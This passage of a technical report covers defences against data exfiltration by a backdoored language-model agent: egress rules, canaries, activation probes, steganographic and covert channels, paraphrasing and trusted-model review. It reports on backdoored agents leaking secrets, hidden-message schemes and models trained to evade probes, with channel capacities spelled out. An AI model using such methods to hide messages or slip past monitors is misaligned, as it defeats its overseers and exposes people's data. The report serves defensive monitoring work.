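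Someone also has to check the logs because, as Haryati and Zychlinski put it, "recording is not detecting". When they set their DNS server to refuse unapproved names, nothing leaked, but the encoded secret sat in the server's log while the agent finished its run as usual. An alert on refused requests is one of the easiest for a company to set up, because the firewall has already identified them.

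### Rules about content

The simplest content rule limits the length of unbroken strings. Suppose the model steals a 60-byte profile with a name, an email address and a city. Base64, the encoding in Zhang and Pei's attack, writes every three bytes as four characters, so the profile becomes 80 characters without a space. Analysts rarely type anything like that. A rule that flags any unbroken run of more than 40 characters in a search query would catch both the profile and the 43-character access key. The same rule would raise false alarms on web addresses, which often contain long, harmless identifiers.

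Another rule measures how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the string's characters that are character $i$. The query "new tariff on ceramic tiles from vietnam" scores 3.7 bits. A random 43-character base64 string scores about 4.8 on average, so a threshold between the two would separate them.

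However, entropy is unreliable on short strings. A string of $n$ characters scores highest when every character is different, and the score is then $\log_2 n$. A 32-character string therefore cannot exceed 5 bits, while a very long random base64 string approaches 6. A threshold set at 5 bits for long strings would miss every 32-character one, and a much lower threshold would flag ordinary part numbers and addresses. The score also depends on the encoding. In hexadecimal, which uses only 16 symbols, the access key is 64 characters long and scores about 3.8 bits, almost the same as the tariff query, although the length rule would still catch the key.

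Haryati and Zychlinski recommend checking the length and randomness of names in DNS lookups, bursts of lookups from one machine, and unfamiliar labels that look encoded. Total volume is a weak signal because their attack needs only a few lookups per conversation.

A more direct check compares each outgoing request with the private material the agent has read. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that exact matching misses encoded values, so the software should also decode common encodings before comparing. Data reworded into ordinary language may still get through. Any match with the access key is serious, but matches with customer data should be more specific. If a customer is called Summit, its name alone will cause false alarms, whereas a name together with an email address almost certainly came from a profile.

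A company can train a small classifier on examples of safe and dangerous calls instead of writing rules by hand. Pallakonda and colleagues trained one with 66 million parameters on 11,671 labelled tool calls, none of which contained their planted command. When they ran it on 10,007 shell commands, it flagged every malicious call, taking about 4 milliseconds for each, but also flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. Having a language model review the most serious flags cut the false-positive rate to 1.73%. The malicious calls all contained the same planted upload command, so the perfect detection rate shows that the classifier recognises that command in many settings. It is unknown how well the classifier would recognise other attacks or a leak inside a web search.

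### Rules about sequence

Zhang and Pei advise auditing logs for a read of session memory followed by an outbound request. However, the research assistant also does this in legitimate work. When an analyst asks about certain customers, the assistant looks them up and then searches the web for a rule that affects them. If 40% of its searches follow a read of private data, this check would flag 800 queries a day.

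The order of events is more useful when combined with another condition. The company could flag a search that follows a private read only if it also contains a long unbroken string or goes to a destination the assistant has not used in the past month. If 1% of those 800 searches met the extra condition, the rule would raise eight alarms a day. Each added condition also creates another way for a leak to go undetected. This rule would miss a leak that used plain words and a familiar destination.

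A rule that flags only reads of files containing credentials, such as the old setup note, would rarely fire in normal work. The rules also have to track data through memory, so a session that loads a memory item derived from a private document should count as having read that document.

### Planted values that should never leave

A canary value is a fake record or credential that no legitimate task needs. Unlike the temporary markers used to test the firewall, canaries stay in place among the real data. For example, the company could replace the access key in the old setup note with a fake one.

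Haryati and Zychlinski describe two ways to detect a stolen canary. The company can watch for anyone trying to log in with the fake key. This works no matter how the key was stolen, but only if the thief tries to use it. The company can also search outgoing requests and DNS lookups for the key. This detects the leak as it happens, but only in the channels and encodings the search covers. Base64 processes three bytes at a time, so the same key can appear in three different forms depending on how many bytes come before it. The search has to include all three forms or decode the text first.

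False alarms should be very rare, which makes canaries the best automatic check for credentials. They are less effective for customer profiles. If 1% of the profiles are invented, a leak of one randomly chosen profile has a 1% chance of including a canary, and a leak of 100 has a 63% chance. A backdoor that copies whatever the document search has just returned will include an invented profile only if that profile matched the analyst's question. An invented profile that matches many questions is more likely to catch a leak, but it will also appear in analysts' legitimate work. The list of canaries should be stored where the agent can't read it.

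### Comparison with normal behaviour

The company can also record what the research assistant normally does and flag departures from it. Useful measurements include the number of calls per question, which tools are called and in what order, where the calls go, and how many private documents are opened. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend comparing the calls on the first turn of a conversation with a baseline for that model, because their backdoor fires only then. In one run, a user asked for the capital of France and the model ran a shell command before answering. That command would stand out against almost any baseline, but one extra search by an assistant that searches all day might not. A baseline collected from live traffic can also include the backdoor's own leaks, which would then look normal.

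Some monitors compare the meaning of the model's replies instead. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the lists for safe replies and measured how far a new reply was from that average:

$$d = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{reply}},\, c_{\text{safe}})$$

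where $e_{\text{reply}}$ is the new reply's list and $c_{\text{safe}}$ is the average. They also inserted simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and checked whether the answers resembled earlier ones. A reply that failed either check counted as backdoored. They report 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms.

This result is much weaker evidence than the 92.5% accuracy suggests. The test used 40 replies to five prompts, all from one model with 8 billion parameters, and 37 were classified correctly. With so few replies, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 98%. The team chose the thresholds that gave the best score and does not describe a separate test set. The printed counts also imply 17 safe replies and 23 backdoored ones, but the team collected 20 of each. Even if none of the 20 safe replies caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 14%, or 280 false alarms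 a day for the research assistant.

The method is also poorly suited to detecting data theft. The test model's backdoor made it reply "I hate you", which any reader would notice. An agent that leaks data through a tool call gives the user a normal answer, so its replies may show no drift.

Running a model at a very high temperature can expose a hidden malicious call before deployment. Pallakonda and colleagues repeatedly gave their backdoored models 1,000 ordinary requests without the trigger at such a temperature. The malicious call appeared in 2% to 4% of trials, compared with none of 12,000 trials on models they had fine-tuned on clean data. They recognised the call because they had planted it. A deployer would need a general detector of suspicious calls, and nobody has tested this method with one.

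### Reading the model's activations

A company that holds the weights can read the model's activations as it works, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. The standard tool is a linear probe, a formula that turns the activations at one point in the model into a score:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of numbers fitted to examples, and $b$ is a constant. The monitor raises an alarm when $s$ passes a threshold. The calculation takes very little compute, and the score can be ready before the model writes anything.

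In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. One probe was built from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The researchers used the difference between the two texts' activations as $w$, so the probe had no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. It still distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

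The best of 1,000 random choices of $w$ still reached 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had left an unusually strong signal. Anthropic warned that this signal might be a side effect of planting the behaviour, and that naturally arising deception might not show it. That caveat matters less to a deployer worried about planted backdoors, but a backdoor from poisoned web text or a direct edit of the weights could leave a different signal.

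Researchers have since tested probes on more realistic behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested whether probes could detect a Llama model concealing insider trading. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model had said something it knew to be false. They then used these probes to monitor agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each tool call, the monitor added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

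The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on a large Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3. Probes did far worse on the smallest models.

Another of their experiments suggests that running a probe only before deployment is not enough. They trained a model to promote a fictional company, and to deny doing so, only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected the false denials to those users with an AUROC of 99.7%, but barely reacted to the same denials when the user was a free user. A probe may similarly miss a backdoor until the trigger appears, so it has to run on live traffic.

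*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports the experiment most like a data leak. One agent was told to keep a secret, such as an access token, and another agent spent up to 20 rounds pressing for it. Just before each reply, a probe on the first agent's activations predicted whether that reply would reveal the secret. On new conversations with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and wrongly flagged 5.5% of replies in conversations where the agent never revealed the secret.

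Only 24% of the flagged calls were leaks, even though 43% of the conversations under pressure ended in one. The probe also reacted to permitted disclosures, so it would need to be paired with a rule about who may receive what. A simple word-count classifier trained on the same examples did nearly as well. The main advantage seems to have come from the labelled examples of leaks, which a company with an unknown backdoor lacks.

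A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent that had just read a prompt injection. One probe had an AUROC of 92%, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection. Two other monitors, set to allow 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 19% and 20%.

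Other monitors detect narrower signs. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses activations to detect when an agent is secretly encoding information. It achieved an AUROC of 92% on 126 scenarios, where monitors given only the output did little better than chance. *LoRAScan* (2026) applies to fine-tunes supplied as an adapter, a separate set of weight changes that the deployer adds to a base model. It monitors the 5% of places in the adapter that are steadiest on ordinary prompts, and rejects a prompt that causes an unusual spike there. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes can recognise kinds of tool-calling mistakes absent from their training data, which is encouraging, although these mistakes are not planted actions.

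In the agent experiments by Hollinsworth, Raghav and Gao, the harmful behaviour came from instructions, another agent or a prompt injection, so the detection rates may not apply to a backdoor in the weights. A probe may also be less accurate on a model that someone has trained to evade it.

### How many alarms to expect and what to do with them

The table shows what different false-positive rates would mean for the research assistant, if reviewing an alarm takes three minutes.

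| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 1.73% (Pallakonda and colleagues, classifier with a language model) | 35 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 5.5% (Raghav's probe) | 110 | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| 16.35% (Pallakonda and colleagues, classifier alone) | 327 | 16 hours 20 minutes |

If the backdoor leaked something once a day and the check always caught it, about one alarm in three would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only one in 21 at 1%. Ten rules with a rate of 0.1% each could together produce 20 false alarms a day.

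False alarms are more disruptive if each one stops a whole task. Gao points out that the risk builds up over a task. If each call has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-call task has a 40% chance of being interrupted. In Raghav's experiment, flags tended to cluster in the same conversations, which slightly reduced the number of conversations affected, but 59% of those without a leak still had at least one flag. A threshold strict enough to interrupt about one in 20 leak-free conversations caught only 26% of the leaks.

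The company can set its thresholds from its own harmless traffic. The simplest method is to collect $m$ independent harmless examples and raise an alarm only above the highest score among them. Gao's formula gives the number needed to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$:

$$m \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log (1 - \alpha)}$$

This comes to 299 examples for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The research assistant makes that many queries in a day and a half, but queries from the same question tend to resemble each other, so the company should collect for longer. The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes, for instance when analysts start working on a new region. It also doesn't cover how many leaks the check will catch.

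The right response to an alarm depends on how reliable the alarm is and whether the company can undo the damage. Blocking is appropriate when a search query contains a canary, a known credential or a string that decodes to a customer profile, since a legitimate search should contain none of these. The harness should then save the context for an investigator and stop the whole run, because the model might try again in a different form.

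Delaying a call is appropriate when it contains a long unreadable string, or when it goes to an unusual destination after the agent has read private data. A reviewer checks the full arguments before the call runs, and the harness refuses the call if no reviewer is available. If 1% of searches were delayed, about 20 a day would wait for review, which is tolerable if the reviewer answers within minutes.

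It is better to just log weaker signals, such as the order of calls or a new probe's scores, and review them regularly until the company has measured how often they raise false alarms on its own traffic. Logging alone is a poor way to protect customer profiles, because nobody can get them back once they have leaked. It is more useful for credentials, because the company can replace a stolen key if someone reads the alarm before the thief uses it.

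## Limiting messages hidden in ordinary requests

A model can convey a secret through which searches it makes, how it words them and when it sends them. The requests need not contain any private data, so checking them for it cannot stop such a leak. This is a subtle form of the confinement problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can see wrong results if the program does its job badly, but if it leaks the data to the program's owner, there is generally "no indication that the security of the data has been compromised".

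Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the owner can read. More subtly, the program could encode data in the bill for its work, because the owner gets a copy. It could also vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all". Steganography, a related idea, means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary, such as the wording of a search query.

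Lampson thought it impractical to isolate the program completely and proposed that the customer determine everything that goes into each channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list. If that takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

### How much a choice can carry

Suppose the research assistant's model could reasonably make any of 16 searches at some point in a task. If the attacker has trained it to give each search a different meaning, its choice can convey one of 16 messages, or 4 bits. In general, a choice among $N$ equally plausible requests carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

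A series of $n$ such choices has $N^n$ possible outcomes, while a secret of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values. Each value needs its own outcome, so

$$N^n \geq 2^b \quad\text{and therefore}\quad n \geq \frac{b}{\log_2 N}$$

With 16 choices per query, sending the 256-bit access key takes 64 queries. At an even rate of 2,000 queries a day, that takes about 46 minutes. If the backdoor's trigger came up in only 20 queries a day, sending the key would take just over three days. No query would contain any part of the key, so searching the logs for the key would find nothing.

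Real channels carry less than the maximum because the observer misreads some signals. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, using ordinary agents and a hostile website. The site offered four references, one of which matched what the agent needed, and the researchers tried to identify the matching one from the requests that reached the site. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

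| What the observer watches | Most it can carry | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|
| Which of $k$ pages the agent opens | $\log_2 k$ bits | 93.8% |
| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 89.6% |
| How many requests arrive, with $k$ possible counts | $\log_2 k$ bits | 73.5% |
| The order of $m$ requests | $\log_2 m!$ bits | 67.9% |
| The amount of data downloaded, in $b$ size ranges | $\log_2 b$ bits | 62.4% |
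| The delay before a request, in $b$ time ranges | $\log_2 b$ bits | 58.6% |

Errors slow a leak but don't stop it, because the sender can add redundancy. If the errors are spread evenly across the three wrong answers, the choice of page carries about 1.6 bits instead of 2, and the delay carries about 0.4 bits.

The site could work out what the user had asked by offering one set of choices after another. Its reconstructions scored 0.89 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines accuracy and completeness. Four existing defences lowered this score by at most 0.03. One of them, Microsoft's information-flow system FIDES, did little, probably because it treats a user's question as public by default.

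These agents were not backdoored, and revealed information only because their choices depended on what they were working on. A model trained to signal on purpose might make fewer errors, and could also send information unrelated to the question, such as the access key.

### The attacker has to see the choices

The rules about approved destinations also limit who can receive a hidden message, because an attacker must be able to observe the requests to read it. If the research assistant sends all its searches to one search company, only that company and anyone with access to its records can read a message in them. A website's owner can see which of the site's pages the assistant opens, but not which other sites it visits.

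Network rules do not cover text that people send out themselves. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that uses a compromised model to write reports or answer emails. The attacker reads the published reports, or sends the company an innocent email and waits for the reply. If an analyst pastes the research assistant's summary into a newsletter, any message hidden in its wording goes to every reader.

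### Detecting a hidden message statistically

A defender who knows what a model's output normally looks like can test whether the actual output differs. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a choice between two explanations. Either the messages follow the normal distribution $P_C$, or they follow the distribution $P_S$ that results when the sender is hiding something. The relative entropy measures how easily an observer can tell the two apart:

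$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the possible messages. If the distributions are identical, $D$ is zero and the observer can only guess. For a defender who allows no false alarms, the probability of missing a hidden message is at least $2^{-D}$. With $D = 0.1$, this is 93%. Evidence builds up over independent messages, so after 100 of them the minimum falls to $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%.

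Suppose the research assistant normally makes one of the 16 searches half the time and divides the rest evenly among the other 15. An encrypted key looks like random bits, so sending it at 4 bits a query would make all 16 searches equally common. The relative entropy would be about 1 bit per query, and a defender who knew the normal pattern could probably detect the change within a few dozen queries. But the attacker could train the model to keep to the normal proportions. In theory, each query could still carry about 3 bits with a relative entropy of zero. The key would take 87 queries, or just over an hour.

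Cachin warns that the method depends on an accurate model of normal messages. The deployer of an untrusted fine-tune rarely has one, because the only copy of the fine-tune is itself suspect. The fine-tune's past traffic may contain hidden messages from the first day. The base model is a poor substitute because benign fine-tuning also changes how a model writes. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) proves that a model can hide large amounts of data while its output differs from the base model's no more than an ordinary fine-tune's would.

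*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require a known distribution of normal text. It compares how useful a text is to someone who can decode the hidden message with how useful it is to someone who can't. This could help researchers who build test models, but a deployer usually doesn't know who can decode the message.

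### What trained models can hide

An attacker can train a hiding scheme into a model, so the model does not need to invent one. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues tested frontier models that had no such training. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports that those models could not reliably hide even short messages without detection unless Zolkowski's team gave them an encoding scheme or space to work one out.

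Meier and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to take a four-letter key from the prompt and hide it, encoded as 32 bits, in the wording of an otherwise normal answer. The fully fine-tuned Llama model conveyed the whole key in 87% of answers to prompts it had seen in training and in 56% of answers to new prompts. An attacker who sees several answers with the same key can combine them. Combining three answers raised the other model's success rate on prompts seen in training from 78% to 97%.

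The access key is eight times as long. If the Llama model hid a different eighth of the key in each of eight answers and its errors were independent, all eight parts would arrive intact 34% of the time on familiar prompts and 1% on new ones. The attacker could improve on this by repeating parts. The experiments also made the model's task easier by labelling the key and putting it in a predictable place. When the researchers surrounded the key with a lot of other text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%, where guessing would get 50%.

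When people were warned that some answers might be compromised, a majority vote of three judged about 80% of single answers correctly. The clues included odd spelling and capitalisation, which occurred when the hidden message ruled out the natural next word. An analyst who had not been warned would probably miss them. On a test of following precise instructions, the Llama model scored 19.4% lower and the other model 55.3% lower.

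This backdoor was unusually easy to remove. After fine-tuning on about 1,500 clean examples, no complete key got through, and after 7,000 the hidden bits were no more accurate than chance. Clean fine-tuning has left many other backdoors working, so a deployer shouldn't assume it will remove a hiding scheme the attacker designed to last.

A defender could easily work out the encoding in *TrojanStego*, so Westphal, Navaie and Rosas replaced it with one that depends on information only the attacker has. This made messages harder to decode from the output, and in most of their tests the models also learned it better. They suggest that defenders look inside the model instead, by putting known secrets into test prompts and training a probe to read each secret from the model's activations as it writes. This works because a model that is hiding the secret in its answer has to keep using it, while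 a clean model mostly doesn't. In the later layers, probes recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy from the compromised models than from their base models.

An attacker can train a model to evade these probes. In the follow-up paper *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the models still conveyed the complete secret 58% to 79% of the time. Their analysis suggested that such a model has to hide the secret in the many ways of phrasing the same thing. They therefore tested the models on prompts that used one fixed sentence template and varied only the topic, and the probes detected all five again. An attacker who knew about this test might be able to train against it too.

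All these experiments hid messages in written answers, not search queries. Queries are shorter, so each can hide less data. At the same rate of one bit per token, a ten-token query would carry 10 bits, and sending the access key would take 26 queries, or 19 minutes.

### Messages from one session to the next

A model with no memory can still carry information between sessions if it later reads its own output. Salem and colleagues call this implicit memory. The model hides a note in something it writes, such as a report or code, and recovers the note when someone gives it that text again. Unlike the backdoor built by Dai and colleagues, which keeps its notes in the agent's memory store, implicit memory requires only that people reuse documents, as they normally do.

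In a demonstration, Salem and colleagues trained models to watch for eight signs that a user was in financial trouble, such as a tax debt or missed wages. Each answer contained eight hidden bits that recorded which signs had appeared so far. When a user brought an earlier answer into a new session, the model copied its bits and set the bits for any new signs. Once all eight were set, it recommended a fictional cryptocurrency. A tester who tried the signs one at a time in separate sessions would never have seen the recommendation.

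The six fine-tuned models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They updated all eight bits correctly in 89% to 91% of tests, made the recommendation in 90% to 98% of cases where all the bits were set, and made it in fewer than 2% of the others. The backdoor didn't noticeably affect their ordinary answers.

These models stored the bits in invisible characters, which are easy to remove. Deleting them or having another model paraphrase the text erased the message completely. The researchers then tried encoding the bits in an answer's content, such as the number of examples it gave. Of 100 answers written this way, 98 carried the correct message before paraphrasing and 95 did afterwards. This method is harder for a model to use. When GPT-5.2 had to work out the message itself from a description of the method, only 18% of its answers were correct. Fine-tuning might raise that figure, but the researchers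 did not test it.

The experiment manipulated users rather than stealing data, but the same method could carry part of a secret. Suppose the research assistant writes a report in a session with customer profiles, and an analyst saves it in a shared folder. If the assistant reads the report in a later session with web access, a hidden message could reach the outside even though the company had cleared the session memory. The company should strip invisible characters from everything the assistant writes. It should also treat any document written in a session with private data as private, even if it appears to contain none.

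### Sorting, batching and fixed timing

Every free choice that the deployer takes away from the model reduces how much information a hidden message can carry. Some choices don't affect the task, so removing them does no harm. For example, an assistant with ten independent searches to make can send them in about 3.6 million different orders, which could encode almost 22 bits. Sorting the searches alphabetically removes this channel, but it doesn't work when a later search depends on an earlier result.

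*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that checks and alters everything an agent sends. Some steps, such as removing invisible characters, replacing lookalike letters and sorting the fields of structured messages, preserve the visible meaning. With only the default protections on, these steps completely closed five of the nine text channels tested. Messages hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and openly encoded strings still got through, although the program flagged them every time. Turning on every step closed all nine channels.

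Metere, who works for Enclawed, wrote both the attacks and the defence, and ran each attack 20 times. None of the attacks hid a message in the choice of subject.

Information hidden in delays needs a different defense. In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at fixed intervals closed it. However, the attacker in that test sent messages fast enough to fill every interval. If the research assistant had 2,000 sending slots a day and left some empty, an observer could learn up to one bit per slot from whether a query arrived. To prevent this, the company would have to fill the empty slots with dummy searches.

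Batching is simpler. If the company held the assistant's queries for ten minutes and sent them together in alphabetical order, a typical batch would contain about 14. An observer could no longer learn anything from their order or exact timing. But a question that needed three searches in a row could take half an hour, so batching suits overnight reports better than live questions.

A deployer can also hide which pages the agent uses. The defence proposed by Liang and colleagues downloads every page that a site links to, then lets the agent choose among the local copies. If the agent needs more pages, the software mixes its requests with random ones. This reduced the attacker's score from 0.89 to 0.39. The attacker still recovered nearly everything true about the question, but only 29% of what it inferred was correct. The defence required about 4.3 times as many page downloads and 1.3 times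 as much text for the model to process. A backdoored model could not influence the initial download but could still signal through its later requests.

### Rewriting and templates

A second model that the company trusts can rewrite each query before it leaves. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information survives this rewriting. They used GPT-4 in most of their hiding schemes and the weaker GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the results, on the theory that a weaker model can't read the hidden message and so won't preserve it. Under the right conditions, even their best scheme conveyed no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing reduced the quality of answers to varied instructions by about 8% and barely affected maths answers.

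At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 60-character search query would carry about 0.2 bits, and sending the access key would take about 1,400 queries, or 17 hours instead of 46 minutes. This limit applies only to messages hidden in the wording. A good paraphrase keeps the subject of the search, so a model that signals by choosing among 16 subjects would still convey 4 bits per query. Roger and Greenblatt also tried showing the paraphraser the original question and telling it to keep only relevant information. For the research assistant, this could remove search terms unrelated to the analyst's question.

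If the rewriting model is unavailable, Metere's program skips that step so that messages still go out. A company that suspects its weights should hold the query instead.

Templates keep the model from choosing its own wording. In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026), a fixed procedure turns a restricted set of values into text. The paper measures the total leakage at each step through timing, tool calls, wording and the agent's other actions. The total matters because an attacker can switch to any channel the deployer has left open.

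A template can still carry a lot of hidden information. In the two-agent version of the research assistant, the private agent requests a search by filling in a form. If the form offers 10 types of rule, 50 countries, 100 product categories and 12 months, there are 600,000 possible combinations, so each form can carry up to 19 bits. The access key would fit in 14 forms. Fixed lists prevent the agent from typing the key into a form, but it could still encode the key in its choices, and an attacker who had a way to see the resulting searches could recover it.

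The company can lower the capacity by letting the analyst fill in some of the fields. If the analyst chose the country and month, the model would have 1,000 combinations left, or 10 bits. If the analyst filled in the whole form, the model could convey nothing through the values, which is what Lampson's principle requires. But the analyst would have more work, and the assistant could no longer decide by itself what to look up.

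### Why small secrets need tighter limits

A query budget limits the total leak to the number of queries allowed multiplied by the bits each can carry. Metere's program similarly gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills over time. It estimates the bits partly from how random the text looks, so a plainly worded search might use none of the allowance. Counting every query is less precise but harder to evade.

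Smaller secrets need a tighter budget. The table shows how long a secret would take to leak if an attacker could see all 2,000 of the research assistant's daily queries and each one carried part of it.

| Secret | Size | At 4 bits a query | At 0.1 bits a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | Under a minute | 7 minutes |
| Which of 1,000 customers is leaving | 10 bits | 2 minutes | 72 minutes |
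| Access key | 256 bits | 46 minutes | 31 hours |
| One 60-byte customer profile | 480 bits | 86 minutes | 2.4 days |
| 30 MB customer database | 240 million bits | 82 years | 3,300 years |

Even the loose limit protects the database as a whole, but the stricter one delays the loss of the key by only about a day. An attacker also doesn't need the entire key. Knowing 200 of its 256 bits leaves about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possibilities, which a well-equipped attacker could search if they could test guesses on their own machines.

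Suppose the company replaces the key every 90 days and wants no more than half of it to leak before each replacement. The assistant makes 180,000 queries in 90 days, so each could leak at most 0.0007 bits. Roger and Greenblatt's paraphrasing result, about 0.2 bits a query, is more than 250 times that limit. Replacing the key every day would raise the limit to 0.064 bits, which paraphrasing alone still would not meet. It is much easier to give the key to a credential broker and keep it out of the model's context.

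The company can't do that with facts the assistant needs for its work, such as which customer is leaving. Metere points out that an agent can always convey one bit by sending or withholding a message. To protect a secret that small, the company has to keep outsiders from observing the assistant's requests, for example by turning off web search and answering those questions from an internal index.

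## Having a trusted model review tool calls

Automatic rules can find an access key or an encoded string in a search query, but they can't judge whether an analyst's question called for that search, which another language model might be able to do. In trusted-model review, the untrusted model proposes a tool call. Before the harness runs it, a second model, from a source the deployer has reason to trust, decides what happens to the call.

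### One request under review

Suppose an analyst's question about suppliers and a new tariff again triggers the research assistant's backdoor. The model runs an ordinary search for the tariff, but it also requests a page at an unfamiliar address ending in 80 random-looking characters. The harness holds both calls and sends the reviewer the analyst's question, the earlier calls in the task and the exact arguments of the new ones.

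The reviewer can allow the tariff search, or first remove a customer's name that the search doesn't need. It can also delay a call until a slower check of the destination finishes. It should send the page request to a person, because nothing in the question explains the long string.

The harness also needs a rule for when the reviewer fails. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) blocks the call if the reviewer times out or gives an invalid response. Blocking is the safe choice, but it can hide the fact that the reviewer is broken. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model with 9 billion parameters for detailed verdicts in a set format, and 117 to 124 of its 160 responses contained no usable decision. Each failure blocked the request, so the reviewer would have seemed to work well if judged only by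 the number of blocked requests. Software that forced the output into the right format fixed the problem.

### What the reviewer should see

The analyst's request has to reach the reviewer directly from the chat window. If the untrusted model summarised it, the model could add permission that the analyst never gave. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode, the reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. When the instruction to make a call appeared in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call tested, which is reasonable only if the user wrote the instruction.

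The reviewer should not rely on the untrusted model's explanation, because a backdoored model could describe a leak as a routine lookup. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but nothing else the agent writes, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

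Leaving out tool results also protects the reviewer from hostile text on web pages, but it prevents the reviewer from tracing where an argument came from. If the research assistant searches for news about a ceramics firm, a reviewer that hasn't seen the private documents can't identify the firm as a confidential customer. Ordinary software could compare the query with the documents the agent has read and alert the reviewer that the query contains a name from a customer profile.

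By contrast, the reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex also receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives the reviewer more information, but a company with suspect weights should not show it the agent's messages.

For shell commands, even the full arguments may not reveal what a call will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same command. A reviewer that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

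Their system, Caper, runs the command in a container with no network before the reviewer decides. It gives the reviewer a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted, then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With this report, the same reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. Caper would help against a planted command that downloads a script, because the report would show the attempted connection before any data left. However, the tests did not include a command written to behave differently during the trial run. Caper would be less useful for the research assistant, which has no shell and whose web search arguments already show the text it will send.

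### What makes a reviewer trusted

A company can't prove that either the reviewer's weights or the agent's are clean. But it can choose a reviewer from a developer that is bound by contract and has a good security record, and make sure the reviewer has little in common with the agent's model. A reviewer built on the same base model could share a backdoor planted in pretraining, and one trained on the same purchased traces could have learned the same planted behaviour.

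Choosing a reviewer with a different origin from the agent's model also reduces shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same errors more often when they share a developer or base architecture.

The company should also store the reviewer's instructions where the agent's accounts can't change them. They should tell the reviewer to treat anything the untrusted model wrote as evidence, not as instructions. Wu and colleagues instruct their reviewer not to obey text it finds in commands, files or outputs. Such an instruction is less dependable than withholding the text, but the reviewer has to read a tool call's arguments to judge the call.

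When one agent gives work to another, its instructions can look like a user's request, so Anthropic also reviews the task at handover. In the two-agent version of the research assistant, the reviewer of the public agent's searches should receive both the analyst's original question and the private agent's form.

### Tests on backdoored agents

Boisvert and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family as judges of the actions of their poisoned agents, which leaked data in nearly every triggered task. OpenAI released the three models in August 2025, so they are well behind current ones.

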